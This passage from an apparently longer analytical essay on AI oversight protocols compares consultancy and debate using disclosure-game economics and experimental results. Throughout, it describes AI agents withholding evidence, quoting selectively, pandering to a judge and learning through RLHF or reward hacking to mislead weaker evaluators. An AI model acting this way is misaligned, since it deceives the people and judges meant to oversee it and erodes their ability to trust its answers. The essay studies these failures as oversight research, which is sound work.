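$$P(A\mid\text{no proof})=\frac{1-h}{(1-h)+1}=\frac{1-h}{2-h}$$

If a proof exists half the time ($h=0.5$) and the advocate shows none, the probability of A is 1/3. It falls to 0.09 at $h=0.9$ and to 0 at $h=1$, which is the unraveling result.

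An agent that is free to choose its side has no need to defend A when it holds a proof of B, because it can pick B, show the proof and win. So if it picks A without a proof, it has no proof of B either. If it has no other reason to favour the truth and tosses a coin when it has no proof, the judge's probability of A stays at 1/2 however large $h$ is.

At $h=0.9$, the same unproved case for A should leave the judge with a 9% probability that A is correct if the experimenter assigned the side, and 50% if the agent chose it. The missing proof counts against the assigned advocate because that advocate may be hiding a proof of the other answer. An agent free to choose would have argued for the other answer if it had such a proof.

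A judge who starts undecided and reasons correctly is equally accurate whether the agent is free to choose its side or is assigned one. The judge is right with probability $(1+h)/2$, which is 75% at $h=0.5$ and 95% at $h=0.9$. The judge sees twice as many proofs from a free agent, but learns nothing when a free agent shows no proof. When an assigned agent shows no proof, the judge can usually reject its side.

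The free agent is more useful to a judge who already leans one way. Suppose the judge starts 80% sure of A and $h=0.5$. If the experimenter assigns the agent to A, the judge accepts A with or without a proof and is right 80% of the time. If the experimenter assigns it to B, a proof of B sometimes corrects the judge, which raises accuracy to 90%. Assigning the side by coin toss gives 85%. A free agent that always uses its proofs gives 90%, because it picks B exactly when it can change the judge's mind.

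But a free agent may not always use its proofs. When the judge leans that strongly towards A, an agent with a proof of B could also win by picking A and hiding the proof. Even if every such agent did this, A would be right in two-thirds of the cases where an agent defended it without proof, so the judge would still accept it. An agent that earns a fixed reward for agreement is therefore indifferent between revealing the proof and hiding it. Roger's graded reward removes this indifference, because a proof of B makes the judge certain and an unproved case for A never does. The same reward made honest choice harder when claims could not be checked.

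Free choice also does not help if the agent wants the judge to accept A whatever the truth, because it will then hide any proof of B. The judge should treat its silence exactly like an assigned advocate's. A judge may not know which kind of agent it faces, and even a few agents of this kind can do a lot of damage. Suppose that $h=0.9$, the judge starts undecided, and one agent in ten wants A to win whatever the truth, while the rest only want agreement. After an unproved choice of A, the judge should now give A a probability of 28% instead of 50%. The agents that only want agreement can usually prove their side, so those that always want A to win make up more than half of the agents that defend A without a proof.

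An agent's choice of side can also be informative without proof, because the agent may know the answer without being able to prove it and may slightly prefer to defend what it believes. The judge then has to weigh the choice as cheap talk, and should not also penalise it for the missing proof as if the agent had been assigned its side.

The experimenter could instead punish assigned advocates for hiding evidence. Kartik and colleagues discuss costs of concealment, such as the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In the two-answer example with a graded reward, if every advocate revealed any proof that went against its own side, silence would leave an undecided judge at 50%. An advocate that hid such a proof would then earn half the maximum reward instead of nothing. To deter this, the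 expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it) would have to be at least half the maximum reward.

### Genuine quotations, unfair selections

Outside mathematics and programming, an agent can seldom prove its answer. It more often has many small pieces of evidence, some of which support a wrong answer. Michael et al. and Khan et al. took their questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and let the debaters quote from the text, which the judge could not see. In Khan et al.'s experiments, a program checked each quotation against the text and showed the judge whether the words appeared there.

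This check proves that the words exist, but not that they give a fair picture of the story. The character who speaks them may be lying, or the next paragraph may reverse their meaning. Gao similarly notes that a receiver can more easily verify that a set of observations is real than that it is complete.

Milgrom analyzed a version of this problem in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst of those reported. The buyer isn't fooled but learns less than he would from a full account.

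Passages an agent picks to support its side should persuade the judge less than a random sample would. How much less depends on how easily the agent can find passages that support a wrong answer. Suppose ten passages in a story bear on the question, and each independently supports the right answer with probability 0.7 and the wrong one with probability 0.3. The judge starts undecided and asks the agent for three passages that support its side. If the three were a random sample, they would multiply the odds in favour of that side by $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or 12.7, and the judge should be 93% sure. But an agent with an assigned side can almost always find three such passages if its side is right, and can find them 62% of the time if its side is wrong, so the judge should be only 62% sure after seeing them.

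An agent that chooses its side is a slightly better source. Suppose it picks the side for which it can find three passages, and tosses a coin if it can find them for both. After reading its quotations, the judge should be 69% sure of the agent's answer, because an agent that could support only one answer will have picked that one.

| Judge's confidence in the agent's side | Three supporting passages | Five supporting passages |
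|---|---|---|
| If the passages were a random sample | 93% | 99% |
| Agent with an assigned side | 62% | 86% |
| Agent that picked a side it could support | 69% | 90% |

Asking for five passages makes selection much harder, because an agent can find enough support for both answers only when the ten passages split evenly. So a judge can limit unfair selection by demanding more evidence, as long as the judge has time to read it.

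These figures rely on the judge knowing that the story contains ten relevant passages, which a judge who has not read the story will not know. Gao studies a sender with a very large set of data and a receiver who is unsure how large it is. In equilibrium, a sender with bad news deletes observations until what remains looks like the complete data of a sender with good news. Suppose 70% of relevant passages support the right answer. In a long text with 100 relevant passages, an agent defending the wrong answer has 30 that help it and 70 that hurt it. It can present the 30 along with 13 of the others. These 43 passages look like the full set from a shorter text in which the agent's answer is right.

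The agent includes the 13 unfavourable passages because a one-sided record would make the judge suspicious. A judge should therefore not give an agent too much credit for volunteering some evidence against itself. In Gao's model, this kind of imitation helps senders who have a lot of data and a bad case, at the expense of senders with little data and a good case, who are doubted even though they reveal everything. The imitation stops working if the receiver knows how much data the sender has. Telling the judge how long the text is would help, though the number of relevant passages matters more than the number of words.

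Rules about how an agent may select evidence can also help. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to investors, who don't know when this trial period began. The manager can drop the earliest weeks from the fund's record but cannot cut a bad week out of the middle. Suppose the weekly returns were low, low, high, low, high, high, and investors care only about the number of high weeks minus the number of low ones. The last two weeks and the last four weeks both give a difference of two. Jiang shows that in equilibrium the manager reports at least the last four, including the bad one, because some funds with shorter histories could not show as much. However long the record is, investors still suspect earlier losses. A debater that had to quote whole pages would be in a similar position, since it could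 choose the pages but not remove an awkward sentence from one of them.

In Dye's model, better information and easier communication lead to fuller disclosure, because a sender who is more likely to have evidence reveals more of it. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for agents who pass evidence on to their successors. As the obstacles to communication vanish, these agents conceal everything except the kind of signal that most strongly supports their case. The results differ because of what the audience is unsure about. Dye's receiver doesn't know whether the sender has any evidence, whereas the successors are uncertain in a different way about what evidence their predecessors had.

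*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) gives a reason to worry less about selection. It models someone who can tell an evaluator a few facts from a long list, such as a patient talking to a doctor, and who does not know in advance how most of those facts will change the evaluation. Even if the conversation happens to bring out the facts that help the patient most, the average gain from this shrinks to zero as the list grows. But Iakovlev and Liang find that this result can fail when the person knows beforehand what certain facts imply, and a debater that has read the story knows which passages help its side.

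A receiver can still be misled when both sides choose which evidence to show. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) give an example in which one in five observations is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows an equal number of 4s, a receiver who averages them gets 6.5, even though every number is genuine.

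*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in an experiment with people, varying how much evidence the sender had and how much of it the sender could show. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. Cao and Sun nevertheless read these results, along with earlier experiments on silence, as evidence that receivers do not correct enough for selection.

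### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports the best-known of those earlier experiments. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or stayed silent, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses. If the unraveling argument held, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

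Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, including some middling ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, and their stated beliefs show that they overestimated the withheld numbers. Withholding a middling number was therefore a sensible response to them. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A judge who learns the right answer after every debate might do better, but scalable oversight is meant for questions where nobody can supply that answer.

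Silence about one of two facts is even harder to interpret. In the lab experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who had two attributes to disclose revealed more bad news than senders who had one. They expected receivers to become more suspicious of a missing attribute, especially when the sender had disclosed the other, but the receivers did not. A judge who responded like these receivers would see an agent admit one weakness and not ask why it had left out another.

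Films provide a test outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues collected data on all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios hid 163 of them from critics. These films were mostly bad. Their average critics' score was about 30 out of 100, compared with about 50 for all films, and all scored below 67. If audiences had drawn the right conclusion, a hidden film would have earned no more than an equally bad film with reviews. After adjusting for budget, advertising, genre and other differences, they found that hidden films earned 20% to 30% more in the United States. When they matched hidden films with reviewed films that studios had been about as likely to hide, the difference was roughly 35% to 55%.

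Studios choose which films to hide, and those films might have sold well anyway, so Brown and colleagues warn against reading the figures as the causal effect of hiding a film. But other patterns in the data also suggest that audiences were too trusting. Viewers rated hidden films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than comparable films with reviews, as one would expect if they had hoped for something better. The extra revenue was also smaller in foreign markets such as Mexico, where films often opened after the American reviews had appeared. Hidden films with unusually large marketing budgets did worse, which is evidence against the idea that unusually good trailers explain the extra revenue.

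Studios could have profited by hiding more films than they did. If audiences had treated every unreviewed film as average, studios would have gained by hiding about half of their films, but they hid only about one in nine. The share they hid rose from about 6% in 2000–2005 to about 18% in 2006–2009, and the extra revenue from hiding films was clear only in the later period. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first expected audiences to be more suspicious of unreviewed films than they were, and that studios learned faster than audiences did. Similarly, a model rewarded by a judge who treats silence leniently has many chances to learn that withholding evidence works, and could withhold more as training goes on.

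A judge who is not sceptical enough loses more accuracy when the experimenter assigns the side. In the earlier case, where A and B are equally likely, consider a judge who gives silence no weight and tosses a coin whenever there is no proof. With an assigned agent, this judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 63% at $h=0.5$, and from 95% to 73% at $h=0.9$. With a free agent that wants only agreement, accuracy stays at 75% and 95%, because the missing proof carries no information. The people in these studies were not that naive, so their losses would be smaller. If the agent wants a particular verdict, however, free choice does not protect the trusting judge.

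## Choosing a side when the truth is easier to argue

Most arguments are stronger than an empty claim but weaker than a proof. An agent can make a case for either answer, but the judge may find one case stronger. In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that if the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, an agent that is trained to convince and free to choose its side will learn to defend the right answer. Roger means this to hold even for a scheming agent that knows more than the judge and would prefer the judge to be wrong.

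### Why the agent would pick the stronger case

Suppose an undecided judge would give "stays the same" a probability of 80% after hearing the best case for it, and "rises" 60% after hearing the best case for that. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the judge hears only one case. Under Roger's graded reward, the agent earns 0.8 for defending the right answer and 0.6 for defending the wrong one. The difference of 0.2 is the convincingness gap. A bonus for wrong verdicts would now have to be larger than 0.2 to make the agent defend the wrong answer, whereas 0.01 was enough in the cheap-talk game.

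The gap between the two cases also has to outweigh what the judge already believes. The best case for "stays the same" multiplied the undecided judge's odds by 4, and the best case for "rises" multiplied them by 1.5. Suppose these arguments have the same effect on a judge who begins 60% sure that the level rises. That judge would end up 73% sure of "stays the same" if the agent argued for it, or 69% sure of "rises" if the agent argued for that, so the agent would still defend the truth. With a judge who begins 80% sure of "rises", the figures are 50% and 86%, so the agent panders by arguing for "rises". The agent would defend the truth to that judge only if the case for the right answer multiplied the odds by a factor more than 16 times as large as the case for the wrong one did.

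Roger concludes that letting the agent choose its side is usually at least as good as assigning one. When a consultant is assigned a side, the judge has to decide whether the single case it hears is as strong as a case for the right answer would be, and may end up accepting whatever it hears. An agent that picks its side compares the two cases itself, so all that matters is which one is more convincing. The table shows four kinds of question, assuming that the judge accepts any answer it finds more than 50% likely and that the agent knows how convincing each case would be.

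| Judge's probability for the right answer after the case for it | Judge's probability for the wrong answer after the case for it | Judge's accuracy with an assigned side | Deference accuracy with a chosen side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 0% to 100%, depending on the agent's other motives |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, assigning the agent a side works better than letting it choose. The same is true in the third row if the agent wants the judge to be wrong. Roger answers that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. That is true, but the person asking may not know that their question is like this.

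### Costly signals and lying costs

Economists would compare this with a costly signal, an action that reveals something because it is harder for some people than others. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, able workers are worth more to employers, but employers can't tell them apart from other workers. Suppose able workers are worth 2 and the others 1. Completing a course that teaches nothing useful takes effort equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for able workers and 1.5 for the others. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, able workers gain 0.25 by taking the course and the others would lose 0.5. Only able workers graduate, so employers can rely on the degree. If the effort were equivalent to 0.75 for everyone, everyone would take the course and employers couldn't use the degree to identify able workers.

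An agent that defends "rises" when the level actually stays the same gives up some of the judge's approval. It would give up none if the level really did rise. The difference arises because the judge can tell a good case from a bad one.

Lying can also carry a penalty for the sender. Navin Kartik's 2009 model of lying costs adds such a penalty to Crawford and Sobel's game, and it grows as the report moves further from the truth. Senders still exaggerate, but over part of the range they do so predictably, so the receiver can work out the truth. Near the top of the scale, where no larger claims are left, many senders make the same claim and the receiver cannot tell them apart.

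A language model may have something like a lying cost. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. A model that argues half-heartedly for falsehoods will be more convincing when it argues for the truth, even if the facts favour neither side. In an experiment, this reluctance looks the same as an advantage in the evidence, but the two may respond differently to training. Rewarding a model for persuasion could remove its reluctance, but it can't change which quotations a story contains.

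### When the agent cannot predict the verdict

Roger also argues that a free choice can be more reliable than a debate. Suppose that how convincing a case turns out to be is partly luck. On some numerical scale, the case for the right answer scores $e$ on average and the case for the wrong answer scores $-e$, and each score varies independently around its average with standard deviation $s$, following a normal distribution. A judge who compares the two cases side by side picks the right answer whenever its case scores higher. The difference between the scores has mean $2e$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so this happens with probability

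$$\Phi\left(\frac{2e}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)=\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,e}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If luck matters much more than the truth, with $e/s=0.1$, the judge is right only 56% of the time.

An agent that knows the average score for each side but can't predict luck always defends the right answer, because it expects a higher score for doing so. This holds even though the judge can barely tell the two cases apart.

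This depends on the agent being unable to predict the luck, an assumption that Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. Suppose instead that it can foresee part of the variation in each score, and that this part has standard deviation $r\times s$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. The agent now picks whichever side it predicts will score higher, and it is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,e}{r\,s}\right)$$

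| How much the agent can foresee ($r$) | Agent's accuracy, $e/s=0.1$ | Agent's accuracy, $e/s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.25 | 71% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 92% |
| 1 | 56% | 76% |
| Side-by-side comparison by the judge | 56% | 76% |

An agent that can predict the judge perfectly does no better than the side-by-side comparison. When the gap is small, most of the advantage is gone once the agent can predict half of the variation. Knowing the judge better makes this agent's choice less informative, because it can tell when the wrong answer happens to have the stronger case.

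Choosing by average score also magnifies a gap that favors the wrong answer. If the wrong answer had the higher average score, with $e/s=-0.1$, the side-by-side comparison would still be right 44% of the time, but an agent that could not foresee the luck would always choose the wrong answer.

An experimenter could get a similar benefit without letting the agent choose its side. At $e/s=0.1$, averaging the scores from 100 independent comparisons would raise accuracy from 56% to 92%. Roger suggests a version that takes less work, called distilled debate, in which a model predicts who would win a debate and the experimenter takes that side's answer without holding the debate. But averaging only reduces errors that vary from one comparison to the next. If the judge always overrates confident prose, for example, all 100 comparisons will contain that error, and an agent can learn to exploit it.

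In another of Roger's models, the agent has to support its answer with quotations, and the judge reads only Spanish, but the agent doesn't know which language the judge reads. The judge is certain of the right answer after reading a Spanish quotation that supports it, and otherwise gives each answer 50%. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, a debate gets the right answer about 51% of the time. An agent that picks its side always defends the right answer, in case the judge can read the text. But the right side earns it only about one percentage point more on average, so a preference for wrong answers slightly larger than that would reverse its choice. If it discovered which language the judge reads, it would have no reason to prefer the truth on the other 98% of texts.

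In Roger's remaining example, which does not involve luck, only a long calculation can show whether a mathematical statement is true. An agent with an assigned side takes a risk by starting the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will support the other side. An agent that has not yet committed to a side can do the calculation first and then defend the result. A researcher commenting on the post replied that a debater could also reason before settling on an answer, if training rewarded it for the answer it chose as well as for its arguments.

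### Whether the gap exists without an opponent

In the comments under *Open consultancy*, Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, objected to the argument. His main objection was that Roger treats how convincing an argument is as a property of the argument alone, when it also depends on the protocol. He said he could give plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and others that it is irrational. A judge who hears only one side might accept it, whichever side it is. In a debate, the judge compares the two, and each debater can attack the other's reasoning.

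In a debate, the judge's probabilities for the two answers must add up to 100%, so making one case more convincing makes the other less convincing. In consultancy, the judge could be 90% convinced by the case for each answer. Khan therefore saw no reason to believe that the right answer has the stronger case in consultancy, even if it does in debate. When the right answer doesn't have the stronger case, he preferred to assign the agent a side, because a scheming agent with a free choice would take every opportunity to mislead. He expected this problem to be worst when the agent is much more expert than the judge.

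Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, largely because how arguments interact matters. But he thought it was an empirical question when this starts to matter and for which tasks. He also maintained that people should be able to identify the kinds of questions where the judge has no useful signal.

They disagree about how many questions fall into each row of the table above, not about its logic. Roger put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning. For GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, he gave 50% to a version in which the agent reasons before it chooses.

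Even if right answers are easier to argue for, training may not find this advantage. Roger notes that an agent could avoid ever making good arguments for answers it dislikes, leaving training no successes to reinforce. An agent might also need only a few wrong verdicts to cause a catastrophe, before training corrected it. He says that debate shares both weaknesses, and that both protocols fail if AIs become persuasive enough to argue equally well for right and wrong answers.

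### Measuring the gap

An ordinary consultancy experiment measures the average gap indirectly. Let $a$ be how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and $w$ how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. If the consultant defends each answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is $(a+1-w)/2$, so

$$a-w=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

With the most persuasive consultants that Khan and colleagues tested, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. Human judges therefore accepted the right answer 56 percentage points more often than the wrong one, while AI judges accepted it only 8 points more often.

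The gap shrank as the consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which one model writes several arguments and a second model, standing in for the judge, picks the one it rates most persuasive. Selection helped consultants on both sides, but it helped those defending wrong answers relatively more, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, and that selection gave them a chance to find deceptive approaches. If so, part of the original gap was a lying cost, and selecting for persuasion reduced it.

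Roger reads the same results more favourably. Correct consultants remained more convincing at every level of selection, and he expects the gap to grow when measured in odds, even as it narrows in percentage points. For example, suppose the judge's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 95% for correct consultants and from 60% to 85% for incorrect ones. The gap halves from 20 points to 10, but the ratio of their odds of acceptance rises from 2.7 to 3.4. An agent chooses the side with the larger reward. But if it also gains something from wrong verdicts, the size of the gap matters too, measured in the units of its reward.

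Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models, and gave each debater one chess-style rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Debaters did better with right answers, and the advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Kenton and colleagues, who tested five debaters on a wider range of tasks in 2024, also found that every debater did better with the right answer. But the advantage grew only slightly with skill on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and it showed no clear trend on the other tasks. The judge heard two cases in both tournaments, so the results can't resolve Khan and colleagues' doubt about consultancy.

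The convincingness gap also depends on what the judge can check. The judge's accuracy rose sharply when Khan and colleagues allowed only quotations from the story. It fell when they allowed only arguments, because experts defending wrong answers could lie more easily. Longer exchanges made incorrect consultants less persuasive, perhaps because the questioner's probing made the judge defer to them less.

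The evidence from people's opinions about public controversies is less clear. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people's accuracy on COVID-19 claims fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when an AI consultant argued against their initial beliefs. This does not show that false claims were more convincing, because people who are right 62.8% of the time have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. A consultant that changed 16% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones would cause the same fall.

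### From an average gap to a choice of side

A positive average gap doesn't mean that the right answer has the stronger case on every question. Suppose the agent can foresee whether the judge would accept each case. It picks the side whose case would succeed if there is only one, and tosses a coin if the judge would accept both or neither. A judge who hears an assigned consultant is right exactly as often as this agent picks the right answer. So an agent that could perfectly predict Khan and colleagues' AI judges would pick the right side only 54% of the time, while an agent that knew only the averages would always pick it.

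A graded reward gives the agent more information for choosing a side, because it can compare how confident the judge would be in each case. Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran an experiment that happens to measure the result of such a comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used QuALITY questions, a small Llama 3 model as debater and consultant, and a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to judge. In their "ensembled consultancy", the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenter averages the two results. This selects whichever answer the judge found more convincing on its own, which is the side an agent would choose if it could predict the judge's confidence exactly.

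| Protocol | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant with an assigned side | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately (ensembled) | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The right answer therefore had the more convincing case on about 72% of questions. Showing the judge the same two cases together added three points, and letting the debaters see each other's arguments added two more. Khan was right that comparison changes how convincing a case is, but the effect in this experiment was small. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that the judge used the debaters' rebuttals.

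They also trained the models to win. Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants raised the share of verdicts they won from 36% to about 50%, without any apparent gain in accuracy. If accuracy stayed near its average of 68%, the consultants' win rate must have risen from about 54% to 68% when they were right and from about 18% to 32% when they were wrong. Both answers would then have become easier to defend, and the gap between the two win rates would have stayed at 36 points.

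The trained consultants seem to have learned about their particular judge. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates with it and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while trained consultants appeared to quote less and mostly repeated the same quotations in their second speech. In the noise model, training consultants increased $r$.

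Roger blamed judge noise for most of consultancy's poor performance. If this noise was mainly random variation in the verdicts, taking the majority of several verdicts on the same transcript should have made consultancy more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that it made consultancy slightly less accurate, though it raised accuracy in debate by 4 points. Their result doesn't rule out chance variation in the quality of the arguments, because every vote was on the same arguments.

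### Training an agent to win approval

All of those consultants had assigned sides. Ordinary training from human feedback is closer to Roger's proposal, because the model picks its own answer and gets more reward when people, or a model trained to imitate them, rate it highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects wrong answers. They trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

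Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the models became barely more accurate. People accepted many more wrong outputs than before.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
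| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent logic and more believable invented evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to read. The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs than before and wrote slightly more tests. If about half of the answers about stories were right, the evaluators' error rates imply that training with the first reward model took them from accepting right answers 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones to accepting them 17 points less often, and that training with the second reduced the gap from 18 points to 4.

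*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems with the story experiment. The stories were cut so short in training that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the story at all. The agent usually could not know the right answer, and nothing in its reward made a right answer easier to defend than a wrong one. When the paper reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A choice like that has a likelihood ratio close to 1, whatever the agent's goal.

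When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the agent and the reward model, switched to a newer model and let it reason first, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. They reran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that people would resist the retrained model's wrong answers. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short. Still, the rerun supports Roger's condition, because the agent learned to choose correctly more often once the source of its reward could tell right answers from wrong ones. But a reward model that can read the whole story no longer has the disadvantage that scalable oversight is meant to address.

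In a more recent experiment, the judge is less capable than the agent but has the same information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. In the version without an opponent, the model chose an answer and wrote a solution. A weaker model then gave eight verdicts, and the reward was the share that accepted the answer. This is an agreement payoff, but the agent can choose among many answers instead of two.

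At first, the model learned to solve more problems. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the judge's approval continued to rise. The model had learned to win approval in ways unrelated to the mathematics, and the judge's checks became shorter and more superficial. Weakening the judge made this happen sooner. The noise model predicts roughly this pattern for an agent whose $r$ increases during training. The agent's choices are most informative when it has learned that correct solutions usually win but has not yet learned which incorrect ones also win.

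The judge's mistakes may be easier to learn than the mathematics. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth of its size, skill at earning the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than skill at finding correct answers. They suggest that a judge makes the same kinds of errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

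The same experiment tested Roger's claim that training can overcome an agent's wish to mislead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong final answers, and its accuracy started much lower than the ordinary model's. Training on the judge's approval taught it to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy reached a similar peak. The gap was therefore large enough to override an explicit instruction to be wrong. With the weakened judge, though, the model learned to solve the problems and then went on to exploit the judge. They also acknowledge that an instruction is a mild test. A model with its own reasons to mislead might avoid trying correct answers, and then training would have none to reward.

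*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters to win a weaker judge's approval raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of early 2026, without training them further, and found that letting a model defend its own solution made the judge more likely to agree with the model, whether or not the solution was right.

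A model that can recognize the truth may still have trouble arguing for it. In a separate test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to assess fixed solutions, using the correct answers to set its reward. The model learned fairly well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the weaker judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

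## What changes when the agent or the judge is bound in advance

In the games so far, the agent saw the question and then picked the side with the highest payoff, and the judge heard the agent and then responded as seemed best. Either might do better with commitment, which means being bound in advance to a rule, even when breaking it would later give a higher payoff. The agent can commit to a rule for choosing sides, and the judge to a rule for scoring or accepting arguments.

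### An agent committed to a rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides in advance which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires the prosecutor to report all the results. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and wants to convict only the guilty.

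The same mathematics applies to an agent that wants the judge to adopt answer A, when A is right on 30% of questions. The agent commits to always defending A when A is right. When B is right, it defends A with probability 3/7 and B otherwise. In 100 questions, it defends A on the 30 where A is right and on 30 of the 70 where A is wrong. A judge who knows this rule and sees the agent defend A should therefore believe

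$$P(A\mid a)=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=0.5$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided judge does what the sender wants. (If the agent lied slightly less often, the judge would strictly prefer A.) The judge then adopts A on 60 of every 100 questions, despite knowing that A is right on only 30. It is correct on the 30 questions where the agent rightly defends A and the 40 where the agent defends B, so its accuracy is 70%. It would also have scored 70% by always adopting B.

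| What the agent does when B is right | How often the judge adopts A | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always defends B | 30% | 100% |
| Defends A with probability 3/7 | 60% | 70% |
| Always defends A | 0% | 70% |

The agent's choice carries information. Its choice of A has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and its choice of B proves that B is right. But the judge would have adopted B without advice, and the choice of A raises the judge's probability for A only to one half. For any starting probability $p$ below one half that A is right, the best rule for such an agent gets A adopted with probability $2p$ and leaves the judge's accuracy at $1-p$, the same as without advice.

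The agent needs to be bound to this rule. Otherwise, once it learned that B was right, it would prefer to defend A every time, and a judge who expected that would always adopt B. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender does at least as well with commitment as with any other way of communicating. So no agent could get a judge who starts at 30% and reasons correctly to adopt A more than 60% of the time. But an agent with evidence may be able to reach 60% without commitment. Titova finds that, in the equilibrium it likes best, a sender with verifiable evidence can do as well as a committed one, because the receiver approves in some cases that it should reject.

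A judge could resist by binding itself in advance to adopt A only when it is at least 75% sure. The agent would then have to cut its false defences of A from 30 in every 100 questions to 10, and the judge's accuracy would rise to 90%. But a judge that wasn't bound would be tempted to adopt A when it was only 60% sure.

### Why an agent that wants agreement has no use for this

The prosecutor's rule works because the agent gains nothing when the judge adopts B. An agent with an agreement payoff can win with either answer. If it commits to defending the right one, the judge always adopts that answer and the agent earns 1 every time, so it cannot gain by sometimes defending A when A is wrong. As in the cheap-talk game, though, the agent also earns 1 every time if it always defends the answer the judge already favours.

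Roger's graded reward breaks the tie. If the judge knows the agent's rule and the judge's confidence is well calibrated, the agent's average reward equals the probability that its side is right. Suppose the judge again starts 80% sure of A, and the agent's beliefs are right 88% of the time. An agent bound to defend what it believes earns 0.97 on the 73% of questions where it picks A and 0.65 on the rest, an average of 0.88. An agent bound to defend A every time earns 0.80. So if the agent could commit in advance, it would do best by defending what it believes, although without commitment it always panders.

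This requires whoever selects the agent's rule to consider how the judge will react to the rule as a whole. Ordinary training instead rewards each answer according to how the judge interprets choices at the time, which made the agent pander.

### Whether a trained model is committed

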